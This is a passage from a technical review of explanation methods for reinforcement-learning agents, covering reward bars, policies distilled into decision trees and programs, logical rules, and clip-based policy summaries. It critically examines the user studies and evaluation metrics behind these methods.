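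*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits expected reward without retraining. A language model reads the code of the reward function and rewrites it to return each type of reward separately. A simulator then runs the agent's policy from the current state and records which rewards arrive and when. In a test on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks, the output showed that the agent first worked on the level in one tank and later on two at once.

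| Method | Splits reward by | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| drQ (Juozapaitis and colleagues) | Type | Named reward types and training with one estimate for each |
| Temporal Reward Decomposition (Towers and colleagues) | Time | Training or retraining with N + 1 outputs per action |
| Simulation (Kim and colleagues) | Type and time | The reward code and a simulator |

### Reward bars in the hands of beginners

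*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether reward bars help people without AI training. The study recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants still had some relevant experience, since half studied engineering and 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal version, adds data on workload and on how participants reasoned.

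The researchers built a small strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four quadrants. At each decision point, it must attack something in one quadrant. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its friends. The six reward types cover damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. A control group saw only the game, while the other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

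At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target and gave their reasons. They saw its choice and the explanation only after predicting, so their predictions depended on what they had learned from earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They also gave smaller bonuses for finer points and smaller deductions for mistakes.

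Only the group that saw both bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = .005). When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who saw bars scored significantly better than those who didn't (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .0858). Both pooled comparisons include the group that saw both displays, so they don't show that either display works alone.

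The results also don't show that two displays are better than one, because the significant result is a comparison with no explanation. Participants with only saliency maps also saw just one row of them, for the action the agent chose, while those with both displays could see four rows. The extra rows could have contributed to both their better descriptions and their difficulties.

The two displays seemed to draw attention to different things:

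| What participants noticed | Number who mentioned it | How many of them had seen the display |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| It considers future score | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| It has an exaggerated fear of harming allies | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| It behaves differently when close to death | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

About half of all participants saw each display, so nine out of 13 and ten out of 15 are not far from what we would expect by chance. The difference is clearer for maximising the score and for the fear of harming allies.

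That fear was a real fault in the agent. The bars predicted heavy losses from damage to friends even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, although the trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other target. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the training algorithm, SARSA, which estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. Some of those moves hit friends, and the estimates still included them after training, when the agent no longer moved at random. Juozapaitis and colleagues make the same objection to SARSA as a basis for explanations. Eight participants noticed the fault, which was hard to see from the agent's play, but they were only about one in eight of those who saw the bars.

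### Predictions and workload

The results for prediction were much less favourable. Accuracy varied widely between decision points, no group improved over time, and each of the four groups did best at several points. At three points, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best. At one of them, a control participant correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both displays tried to combine several factors and predicted incorrectly. At four other points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.

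Reward bars did seem to help participants predict one counterintuitive behavior. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had nothing else to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. At all three decision points with an enemy tank, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them. None of the six reward types was for destroying tanks, which may be why. Even so, 77% of all participants predicted wrongly at the hardest of these points.

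In the journal version, Anderson and colleagues report that the bars were tiring to use. People who saw them rated the task as more mentally demanding than people who saw only saliency maps (p = .007), a moderate difference (Hedges' g = 0.54). The group with both displays also felt more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. Although the game was designed to be simple, its four possible targets and six reward types put 24 bars on the screen.

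The bars also changed how people reasoned. Some participants predicted the agent's move by first imagining which bars would be tallest. Participants shown only the bars did this an average of 3.5 times over the 14 decisions, compared with once for those shown only the maps. This group also referred to the current state of the game less often than any other group. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants may have spent too long looking at the bars, and conclude that it is unclear whether the bars helped with prediction overall.

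Other researchers have since paired reward bars with clips of the agent's behaviour. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) compares reward bars with displays of what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action.

### Whether the bars are faithful

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value adds up and compares the numbers shown in the bars. The bars are therefore more directly connected to its choice than a saliency map, which estimates influence from changes to the input. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, the agent chose its target using totals that included falsely predicted losses. A chart without those losses would have described the game more accurately, but it would have omitted part of the calculation behind the agent's choice.

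The connection between Q-values and actions is weaker when a separate network chooses the actions. In MacGlashan and colleagues' agents, Q-values guide the policy during training but do not select each action. They note that the connection is weaker still if the policy learns from actual returns instead of Q-values. Kim and colleagues' simulations show what the policy would earn in the simulator without using the agent's estimates, so they would probably have missed the agent's expectation of harming allies.

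Even for the simplest agents, the bars show only the last step of the calculation. If the robot responds to yellow vests, its collision term for an aisle with a visitor in ordinary clothes would be close to −0.2. A developer could see that the robot predicts no collision, but not that the missing vest is the reason. A saliency map of the collision term could help, and Anderson and colleagues gave participants who saw both displays separate maps for different bars.

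The estimates can be wrong without affecting behaviour. In the moon-landing game, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the estimate for the crash penalty sometimes rose above zero, although a penalty can't be positive. Forcing the estimate to stay negative made the bars easier to interpret but didn't help the agent learn to land better. Juozapaitis and colleagues found similar errors in their HRA agent and traced them to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Small early errors had fed into later training targets and grown.

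Errors in the estimates can also cancel out, so good behaviour doesn't show that the bars are right. Suppose the robot's estimates for the short aisle were −3.0 for time and −1.0 for collisions, instead of −1.0 for time and −3.0 for collisions. The Q-value would still be 5.0, and the robot would still take the long aisle. But the minimal sufficient explanation would now give time as the reason for taking the slower route.

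A more direct check compares each estimate with the reward the agent later receives. When MacGlashan and colleagues did this, most estimates for their moon-landing agent matched, but the one for landing safely was wrong at the very end. The simulator gave the reward many steps after touchdown, and the state didn't include how long the agent had been waiting. Adding that information improved the estimate. The same check would probably have exposed the fear of harming allies without any participants.

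It works less well for actions the agent rejects, which make up half of every comparison. The robot avoids occupied aisles, so its ordinary deliveries don't show whether −3.0 is right. To test the estimate, someone would have to send the robot down the short aisle repeatedly, preferably in a simulator, and count the collisions.

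## Policies written as trees, rules and programs

Reward bars show what an agent expects from each action, but not how its network arrives at those expectations. Another approach is to express the whole policy in a form that people can read, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program. For the warehouse robot's junction, a tree with one test and two leaves is enough:

```
if someone is in the short aisle:
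    take the long aisle
else:
    take the short aisle
```

This covers every decision at the junction, while a saliency map or a set of bars covers only one. The reader learns under what conditions the robot takes the detour, but not that it does so to avoid collisions.

### Replacing the network or describing it

An algorithm can learn a readable policy, such as a decision tree, directly from rewards, without using a neural network. This is difficult because trees and programs can't improve in small steps the way networks do. A slight change to one weight usually changes a network's behaviour slightly, but a different test at the top of a tree can change every action. Some methods still manage it, including one that Topin and colleagues published in 2021, which produces a decision tree during training.

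The more common approach is distillation, in which a developer trains a network as usual, then fits a simpler surrogate policy to its behaviour. The network can label any state with the action it would take, so fitting the surrogate becomes an ordinary classification problem.

The surrogate tree exactly describes how the robot chooses if the robot runs the tree instead of the network. If the robot keeps running the network, the tree's description can be wrong. For example, if the network responds to yellow vests, a robot running the two-leaf tree would detour around a visitor without a vest, but a robot running the network would not.

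### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced the distillation method VIPER in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying procedure as a loop.

1. Run the trained network and collect the states it visits.

2. Label each state with the network's action.

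3. Weight each state by how costly a mistake there could be:

   w(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

V(s) is the value of state s under the network's policy. If the network always picks the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) equals that Q-value.

4. Fit a decision tree to the labelled states, with heavier states counting for more.

5. Run the tree, collect the states it visits, and label and weight them as before.

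6. Add these to the earlier states, fit a new tree to all of them, and return to step 5 until the planned number of rounds is complete.

Step 5 is necessary because the tree's mistakes lead it to states that the network never visited. If the first tree turns too late and leaves the robot facing a shelf, the network's runs contain no example of how to recover. Kohler and colleagues found that trees and other simple policies performed worse on control tasks and simulated robots when they learned only from the network's runs.

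With someone in the short aisle, the robot's weight at the junction is 6.3 − 5.0 = 1.3. On open floor where two directions have Q-values of 7.0 and 6.9, the weight is only 0.1. A tree limited to one test should therefore use that test at the junction. But the formula compares the best action only with the worst. If the robot could also drive off a loading dock at the junction, with a Q-value of −30, the weight would be 36.3, even though choosing the wrong aisle would still lower the Q-value by only 1.3.

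It is unclear how much the weights help in practice. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees of a given size played Pong about equally well with and without the weights. This contradicts Bastani and colleagues' finding that weighting gives smaller trees, although the later experiment used a different version of Pong, a different kind of tree and a slightly different weight. In the 2025 study, the weighted version did best on Atari games. Weighting can't be applied directly to agents that have no Q-values.

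### Searching for a program

A tree that picks from a list of actions is poorly suited to controlling a car's accelerator, which can take any value in a range. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) instead represents policies as programs in a small language. The language has arithmetic, conditions and two operations on past sensor readings. One retrieves a single reading, and the other combines several, for example by adding them up.

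The designer also supplies a "sketch", a template that limits which programs the search considers. For the racing simulator TORCS, the sketch allowed programs to switch between PID controllers based on sensor readings. PID controllers are standard engineering formulas that correct a quantity using the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

Verma and colleagues first train a network to drive and then look for a program that imitates it. Modifying a program and keeping the changes that earn more reward doesn't work well as a search method, because the reward varies too irregularly from one program to the next.

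1. The network drives a lap, which gives a set H of recorded situations.

2. The algorithm generates a pool of programs that behave similarly to the network, tries them on the track and starts from the one with the highest reward.

3. The current program drives. The algorithm adds some of the situations it gets into to H, together with what the network would have done.

4. The algorithm tries programs with a similar structure, giving priority to shorter ones, and tunes their numbers. It keeps the program e with the smallest total distance from the network N:

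   d = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over all h in H

5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

The resulting acceleration program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, the car's position on the track and its engine speed. Rewritten in ordinary notation, it is:

target = 0.44 within 0.001 of the centre line, otherwise 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed)

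At a steady engine speed of 0.40, this gives an acceleration of about 0.16 on the centre line and 0 elsewhere. The programs completed laps but performed worse than the network. However, they drove more smoothly, tolerated more sensor noise and transferred better to new tracks.

A control engineer could check this formula, but a passenger would learn little from the number 48.79. Verma and colleagues say the language and sketch characterise what they consider interpretable, so the program's readability is largely assumed in the design of the search. The sketch also provided much of the driving strategy.

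### Programs that a developer can edit

INTERPRETER (Kohler et al., 2024) distils a network into a tree and converts the tree into Python code. Tests in the tree can compare two features, as in "is the ball above the paddle?", or check one feature against a number. For Atari games, the method uses object coordinates taken from the game's memory, not pixels.

Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, but failed to control two others, Walker2d and Hopper.

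The edits are better evidence than the scores that the programs are useful. In the submarine game Seaquest, players are supposed to rescue divers, but the reward comes from killing enemies, so the agent collected divers without bringing them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver on board. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of runs, up from 18.6%.

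In Pong, the opponent's height on the screen is 99.9% correlated with the ball's. One of the six tests in the Pong program used the opponent's height, the same kind of shortcut as the yellow vests. The researchers replaced it with the ball's height. The program then played as well as before and no longer did worse in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. A saliency map might have revealed the shortcut, but the developer would not have had a line of code to change.

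The edit repairs only the program and leaves the original network unchanged. The program is also weak evidence about which height the network used, because when two features are nearly identical, the algorithm that fits the tree can pick either. Even if the program had tested the ball's height, the network might still have used the shortcut.

Another of the paper's examples shows that a surrogate can reproduce a policy exactly and still be harder to read. The researchers distilled an expert's one-sentence rule for fertilising maize, which was to apply 27, 35 and 54 units at 39, 45 and 80 days after seeding. The resulting program gave the same outputs but used tests such as "nitrogen − biomass < −930.64" and "nitrogen − days since planting < −39.5". Kohler and colleagues argue that differences between features remain easy to understand because they represent things like distances. That is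 true of coordinates in Pong, but nitrogen minus days has no obvious meaning.

### Rules from recorded behaviour

Inductive logic programming needs only a record of what the agent did in each state, and searches for a short set of logical rules that fits it. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, applied it to a simulated warehouse where two robots fetch requested shelves. People first defined the vocabulary: what a robot is carrying, and the direction and distance of shelves, goals and other robots. One learned rule is:

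```
right :- V1 >= 1; goal(east, V1); ego(g).
```

Under this rule, the robot turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is at least one cell to the east. The complete policy for one robot has ten such rules.

To test the rules, Veronese and colleagues take the steps where the robot performed a given action and count how often the rules produce that action. They call this the activation rate. For the full set of rules, it rose from around 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%, so most of what the robots did remained unexplained. Even this figure may overstate how well the rules match the robots' behaviour, because the formula doesn't penalise a rule for applying when the robot did something else, so a rule that always produced "forward" would score 100% for that action.

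The rules for loading a shelf were the most reliable and held up best in larger warehouses. The researchers suggest movement is harder to capture because a robot can reach the same position in several ways, such as three left turns instead of one right turn. The vocabulary may also be part of the problem. If "north" refers to the map, a robot has to face north before "forward" takes it there, but no rule mentions which way it faces.

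The rules can also be misread, even though they are short. Veronese and colleagues explain that under one rule, an empty-handed robot loads when it is one cell directly below a requested shelf. But the printed rule requires the shelf to be at distance 0 to the east and distance 0 to the south, which more naturally means that the shelf is in the robot's own cell.

### Measuring readability without readers

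User studies are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part. The 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues therefore looks for substitutes for simulatability, which is how well a person can work out the agent's action by following the policy by hand. It uses two measures, based on a distinction by the researcher Zachary Lipton:

- The time a computer takes to choose one action stands for the effort of working out a single decision.
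- The policy's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it.

The number of tests in a whole tree can be much larger than the number used for a single decision, because each decision follows only one path. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 tests, but each decision uses only six of them.

Software can run a large network quickly by doing many operations at once, so a fair comparison needs all policies in the same form. The researchers "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs every operation in sequence. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score regardless of size.

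They compared 15 variants of four types of policy:

| Type | How it chooses | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear policy | One weighted sum of the features per action | Set by the task |
| Decision tree | Tests on one feature at a time | 4 to 128 nodes |
| Oblique tree | Tests that can combine features | 4 to 128 nodes |
| Small neural network | Layers of weighted sums | 2×2 to 16×16 |

Distilling existing networks for 16 tasks produced roughly 40,000 policies. Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by time, but when it was measured by size, networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters.

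No policy type offered the best balance of readability and performance on every task. On both measures, a small network was best for LunarLander, a moon-landing game, and a tree was best for Pong. Simpler policies did not always perform worse. Kohler and colleagues could simplify the LunarLander policy up to a point without losing reward, and only reasonably simple policies solved Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, which has 180 state features. Across tasks, the number of state features was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be.

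The researchers also timed formal verification, in which a solver checks a property for every state in a range. For example, it can check whether a moon lander close to the ground would ever push itself downwards. For small networks, the time rose exponentially as the policies became less readable by either measure. The researchers left out trees because verifying them requires different software, so the times would not have been comparable.

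The main evidence for the two measures is that they agree with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations. But the time a computer takes to do a calculation is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a person. A processor multiplies by 30.830 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, while most people would need a calculator to do the multiplication. The size measure can even give a less readable program a better score, because changing a feature's name from "velocity" to "s[1]" makes the program shorter.

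Following a calculation is also different from understanding the policy. In Mountain Car, a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. The study prints a linear policy that computes three scores and picks the highest:

- Push left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
- Do nothing: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

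At position −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, a velocity of −0.02 gives scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the car pushes left. A velocity of +0.02 gives −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. The policy is to push in the direction the car is already moving, which builds momentum, but someone could do all of this arithmetic correctly without noticing that pattern.

### People tracing trees by hand

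In the INTERPRETER study, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated Pong policies from four methods and scored INTERPRETER's highest for explainability, interpretability and trust. The participants gave their opinions of the policies and did not have to work out any actions.

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, did set such a task. They extend SILVER, a 2025 method by Li, Siddique and Cao that builds readable policies from Shapley values. For Ms. Pac-Man, their version calculates Shapley values for 16 compressed features, as ReShap does, and uses them to group the states into nine clusters, one for each action. It then finds a state on the boundary between each pair of clusters. The original SILVER inferred actions from the clusters, which is unreliable with more than two actions. Qian and Zhao instead label each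 boundary state with the action the trained agent chooses there, then fit a tree to the labelled states.

Nine clusters form only 36 pairs, so the tree is trained on 36 states. One such tree still scored slightly higher than the agent it came from. In the game RoadRunner, another tree outscored its agent even though the two chose the same action only 54.7% of the time.

ReShap, the later method by Qian and colleagues, fits its surrogates to every state the agent visited in 1,000 games, without using clusters. The table shows how much of the original agent's return each surrogate kept. PPO and DQN are the algorithms that trained the agents.

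| Game and agent | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

Linear regression fails because, like ReShap's averaging formula, it treats the action labels as numbers on a scale. Trees did very well on the Atari games, but those scores are for the full trees, which the paper cuts to three levels for readability. The printed trees are therefore not the policies that were scored.

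Both papers include a study in which people traced a Ms. Pac-Man tree. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and the ReShap study had 50 participants. Participants in both studies saw four game states, worked out the tree's action for each and then rated their trust in the tree on a five-point scale. The researchers also recorded response times.

One of the ReShap questions gives three values: 6187.522 for feature 2, 765.015 for feature 4 and 6892.513 for feature 12. On the tree in Qian and Zhao's paper, the answer takes three comparisons:

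1. Feature 12 is below 14173.283, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is below 2304.729, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is below 6694.608, so go left and choose action 7.

Anyone who can compare numbers can answer this question without knowing that it concerns Ms. Pac-Man. The studies count an answer as correct if it matches the tree's output, so a perfect score would not show that participants could predict the original agent's actions or understood its goal. Each study tested only one kind of readable policy, so neither can show that trees are easier to follow than rules or equations.

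Another problem with the ReShap study is that its questions don't match the tree printed in the paper. That tree begins with feature 13 and has thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The questions fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's paper much better. The participants probably traced that older tree, in which case their answers are not evidence about the policies ReShap produces.

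### Depth and features without names

A transparent policy can be too large to use. Each additional level of a decision tree can double the number of leaves, so a tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024. The INTERPRETER paper objects that VIPER's trees can grow too deep for people to do the computation themselves. Limiting the number of leaves helps, but a lopsided tree with 64 leaves can still require 63 tests for one decision.

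Even a shallow tree is of little use if the reader doesn't know what its features mean. In LunarLander, one of ReShap's trees fires the main engine after testing how fast the lander is falling and rotating, which makes sense to anyone who knows the task. The Ms. Pac-Man tree has the same form, but it tests the unnamed compressed features. Qian and colleagues used a language model to put one of its decisions into words, but the explanation was as technical as the tree: the agent chose action 7 "because feature F13 exceeded its root threshold" while two other features stayed below theirs.

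The more readable policies in this section rely on features that people have already named, such as a car's engine speed, the coordinates of a ball or the direction of a shelf. The people choosing these features can leave out something important. The INTERPRETER paper notes that an agent can't learn to respond to the oxygen level in Seaquest if the list of objects omits it.

A robot with a camera has no ready-made feature for "someone is in the short aisle", so it needs a detector, which would normally be another neural network. If that detector responds to yellow vests, the robot still relies on the shortcut, and the two-leaf tree will not show it.

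## Summaries made from clips of behaviour

A policy summary made from clips is a few short recordings of an agent's behaviour, selected by a program. It is a global explanation, and watching it takes no knowledge of machine learning. A warehouse manager watching clips of a robot can see the aisle, the person and the robot, whereas a tree or rule is readable only if someone has named its features. The manager could also learn a lot by watching the robot for a week, but it would spend most of that week crossing empty floor. How much a viewer learns from the summary depends largely on which moments the program selects.

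### Selecting the important moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, treat a state as important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot of future reward:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

For an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value, this is the same number VIPER uses to weight its training examples, so the warehouse junction again scores 1.3 when someone is in the short aisle.

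1. Run the trained agent in a simulator and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.

2. Add the state to the summary if there is room. If the summary is full, add it only if it is more important than the least important state there, which it then replaces.

3. Save the surrounding states as a clip, so that the viewer has some context. Amir and Amir used clips of 40 states, with ten of them after the important one.

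4. Wait at least 50 states before considering another clip, which prevents overlaps.

5. Repeat for 50 simulated games, then show the five clips that remain.

The most important moments in a game may all look alike, so a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, changes the comparison in step 2. It finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one and replaces that state only if the new one is more important. A less important but unusual moment can then stay in the summary.

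Amir and Amir tested both versions on three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the stronger agent. In an experiment with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading about the best agent, possibly because it took more risks early on.

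In another experiment, with 48 people, the odds of choosing correctly between the two weaker agents were about four times as high with the diverse version as with basic HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often mentioned that the diverse version's summary of the weakest agent included a clip of Pac-Man getting eaten.

When 40 people compared the agent trained for 400 games with the one trained for 2,000, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

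### When the score picks the wrong moment

The junction scores 7.8 − 6.3 = 1.5 when the short aisle is empty and 1.3 when someone is in it. A summary with room for only one of these moments would therefore show the robot driving straight down the short aisle and omit the detour. The diverse version could make this worse, because the two states differ only by one person and the program might treat them as near-duplicates and keep only the empty aisle.

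The formula has the same weakness as VIPER's weights: a terrible action that the robot would never take, such as driving off the loading dock, inflates the junction's score. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, encountered this problem in the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine commands. Two of their three agents were clearly biased against some commands, so the Q-values for those commands were unreliable. The researchers replaced the lowest Q-value in the formula with the second highest, which would bring the junction's score back to 1.3.

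This fix can fail when two commands do the same thing. If the robot had two ways to enter the long aisle, both worth 6.3, the junction would score 0. Huber and colleagues note that "left" and "top left" are interchangeable in many Pac-Man states, so their score could be low even when every other move would be fatal.

Both formulas rely on the agent's own estimates, and Amir and Amir point out that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people consider important. For the robot that responds only to yellow vests, the junction would score 1.5 whether the aisle was empty or had a visitor in ordinary clothes in it, so the score would not mark out the clip that a manager most needs to see.

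Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score whole runs instead of single moments. They multiply the gap between the best and worst Q-values by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, then average over the run:

importance of a run = average of [(highest Q − lowest Q) × |V(s) / V(final state)|]

Clifford F and colleagues applied this to runs collected throughout training, both good and bad. In a moon-landing game, the five runs with the highest scores earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The five that ranked highest on the Q-value gap alone earned 117 and ran until the 1,000-step time limit. To explain the best of the top-ranked runs, the method goes back to each step, blocks the action the agent took and lets the agent continue from there. Every alternative earned less, which they offer as the reason for the agent's path.

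The method is better suited to finding a good run than to assessing an agent. It favours states close to success and then picks the top-ranked run with the best outcome, so it would tend to exclude failures like the one that helped people judge the weakest Pac-Man agent. Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that it reveals less about a fully trained agent, whose runs are nearly identical in quality. They did not test whether the explanations help people.

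### Selecting clips from which people can learn the policy

Other methods start from a model of how the viewer learns. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, look for the set T of k states and actions that maximises

similarity(policy that model M infers from T, agent's actual policy)

They compare two models of the viewer. With inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer infers what the agent values and then works out what it would do in a new state. Let w be the values the agent places on things such as time and collisions, and μ the amount of each that it can expect after an action. Each example then limits what w can be:

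w · (μ of the chosen action − μ of a rejected action) ≥ 0

A clip of the detour shows that the robot accepts some delay to avoid risking a collision. A clip of the robot in the empty short aisle shows that it also takes time into account. The program looks for the smallest set of clips that narrows down w as much as the whole policy would.

With imitation learning, the viewer expects the agent to do what it did in similar states, without thinking about goals. The program then adds one example at a time, choosing the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

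Lage and colleagues first used programs to simulate viewers in three simulated tasks. With few exceptions, these programs reconstructed the agent's behaviour best when they used the same model that had been used to make the summary. The researchers then showed summaries to 147 people, who each predicted nine actions of an agent that either prescribed HIV drugs or moved around a grid of coloured tiles.

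| Task | Examples selected for imitation | Examples selected for inverse reinforcement learning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching new patients to similar examples, and only one described working out what a drug was for. Predictions were significantly worse with a summary built on the wrong model of how viewers reason. Part of the gap may be because that summary showed runs of three consecutive states, which probably gave people fewer distinct cases to match.

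In the grid task, people's accuracy depended on how they reasoned but not on which summary they saw. Those who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation. The evidence that a wrong model of the viewer harms understanding therefore comes from one of the two tasks.

### Teaching with demonstrations and mistakes

Some researchers turn the clips into lessons. Narayan's (2025) thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, builds on a teaching loop by Lee and colleagues. The learner watches a robot take the best route, predicts its route in a new setting and, after a mistake, sees the correct route next to their own. A program plans the lessons by tracking many guesses about what the learner believes the robot's priorities are. After each demonstration, the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit it.

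Narayan added erroneous examples, which have helped pupils remember mathematics. Learners see a plausible but wrong route, explain the error and correct it. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes in an earlier study, such as taking a taxi robot through mud because the way around it seemed too long.

Of the study's 39 participants, 14 only predicted routes, 13 also explained their predictions, and 12 worked with erroneous examples. Thirty returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The group that only predicted routes gave fewer correct answers on the later test while the other groups gave more, but these differences were far from significant (p = .590). According to the abstract, the findings suggest better retention, but the difference is too small and inconclusive to support that.

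The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, and these 15 generally predicted the robot better than the others. This agrees with Lage and colleagues' result for the coloured grid. But reasoning this way may not have caused the better predictions, since people who already understood the robot may have found it easier to describe its costs and rewards.

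### Adding saliency maps or reward bars

A clip shows what the agent did but not what it responded to or expected. Two studies, which had some researchers in common, tested whether adding a local explanation helps. Both compared clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS with clips of randomly selected moments, each with and without the local explanation.

Huber and colleagues added saliency maps, shown in green over the video. They recruited 134 people and trained three Pac-Man agents: one on the ordinary score, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with a large extra penalty for getting caught by ghosts. Participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, and gained or lost points for their answers. They also picked the better player from each pair of agents.

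| What participants saw | Score for naming important objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips and saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Compared with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips significantly improved the object scores, with or without maps, and the choice of agent when there were no maps. The maps produced no significant improvement in either task. Their effect came closest to significance when people chose between agents after watching random clips (p = .062) and when people described the agents' strategies in their own words after watching HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = .088).

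With random clips, the maps may even have done harm, since the object score fell by half. The reported p-value of .965 doesn't rule this out, because it appears to come from a one-sided test for improvement.

Huber and colleagues give several possible reasons for the maps' weak results. The highlights were hard to follow in a video, and fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned them. Some people in pilot studies thought an agent was good because its highlights were spread widely, when it had not learned what was important. The maps also failed to distinguish between some actions, so they could not always show why the agent chose one over another.

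*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used reward bars instead. After screening, the study had 127 participants for a driving simulator and 159 for Pac-Man. For each pair of reward types, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritised.

Participants who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who saw only clips, in both the driving simulator (p < .02) and Pac-Man (p < .001). HIGHLIGHTS clips without bars beat random clips only in Pac-Man. Combining HIGHLIGHTS with reward bars was no better overall than showing the bars for random moments, but it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close in value. For a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, the success rates were 55% with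 HIGHLIGHTS and bars, 44% with bars for random moments, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% with random clips alone.

Septon and colleagues offer three reasons why the bars helped more than the maps had:

- Bars show directly what the agent expects from each kind of reward, while a map leaves the viewer to infer how a highlighted region affects the agent's long-term plans.
- The agent uses the numbers in the bars to choose its actions, while a saliency map comes from a separate analysis after training and may not be faithful.
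- The bars appeared next to still images, which are easier to study than video.

They also concede that reward bars may have been "too suited" to the task, which is probably the most important reason.

 

Participants had to rank reward types, and the bars displayed those same types by name and size. For Pac-Man, the researchers also based the correct answers partly on the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers the bars show. Huber and colleagues instead asked about objects and playing strength, so the two studies don't show that bars are better than maps for the same task.

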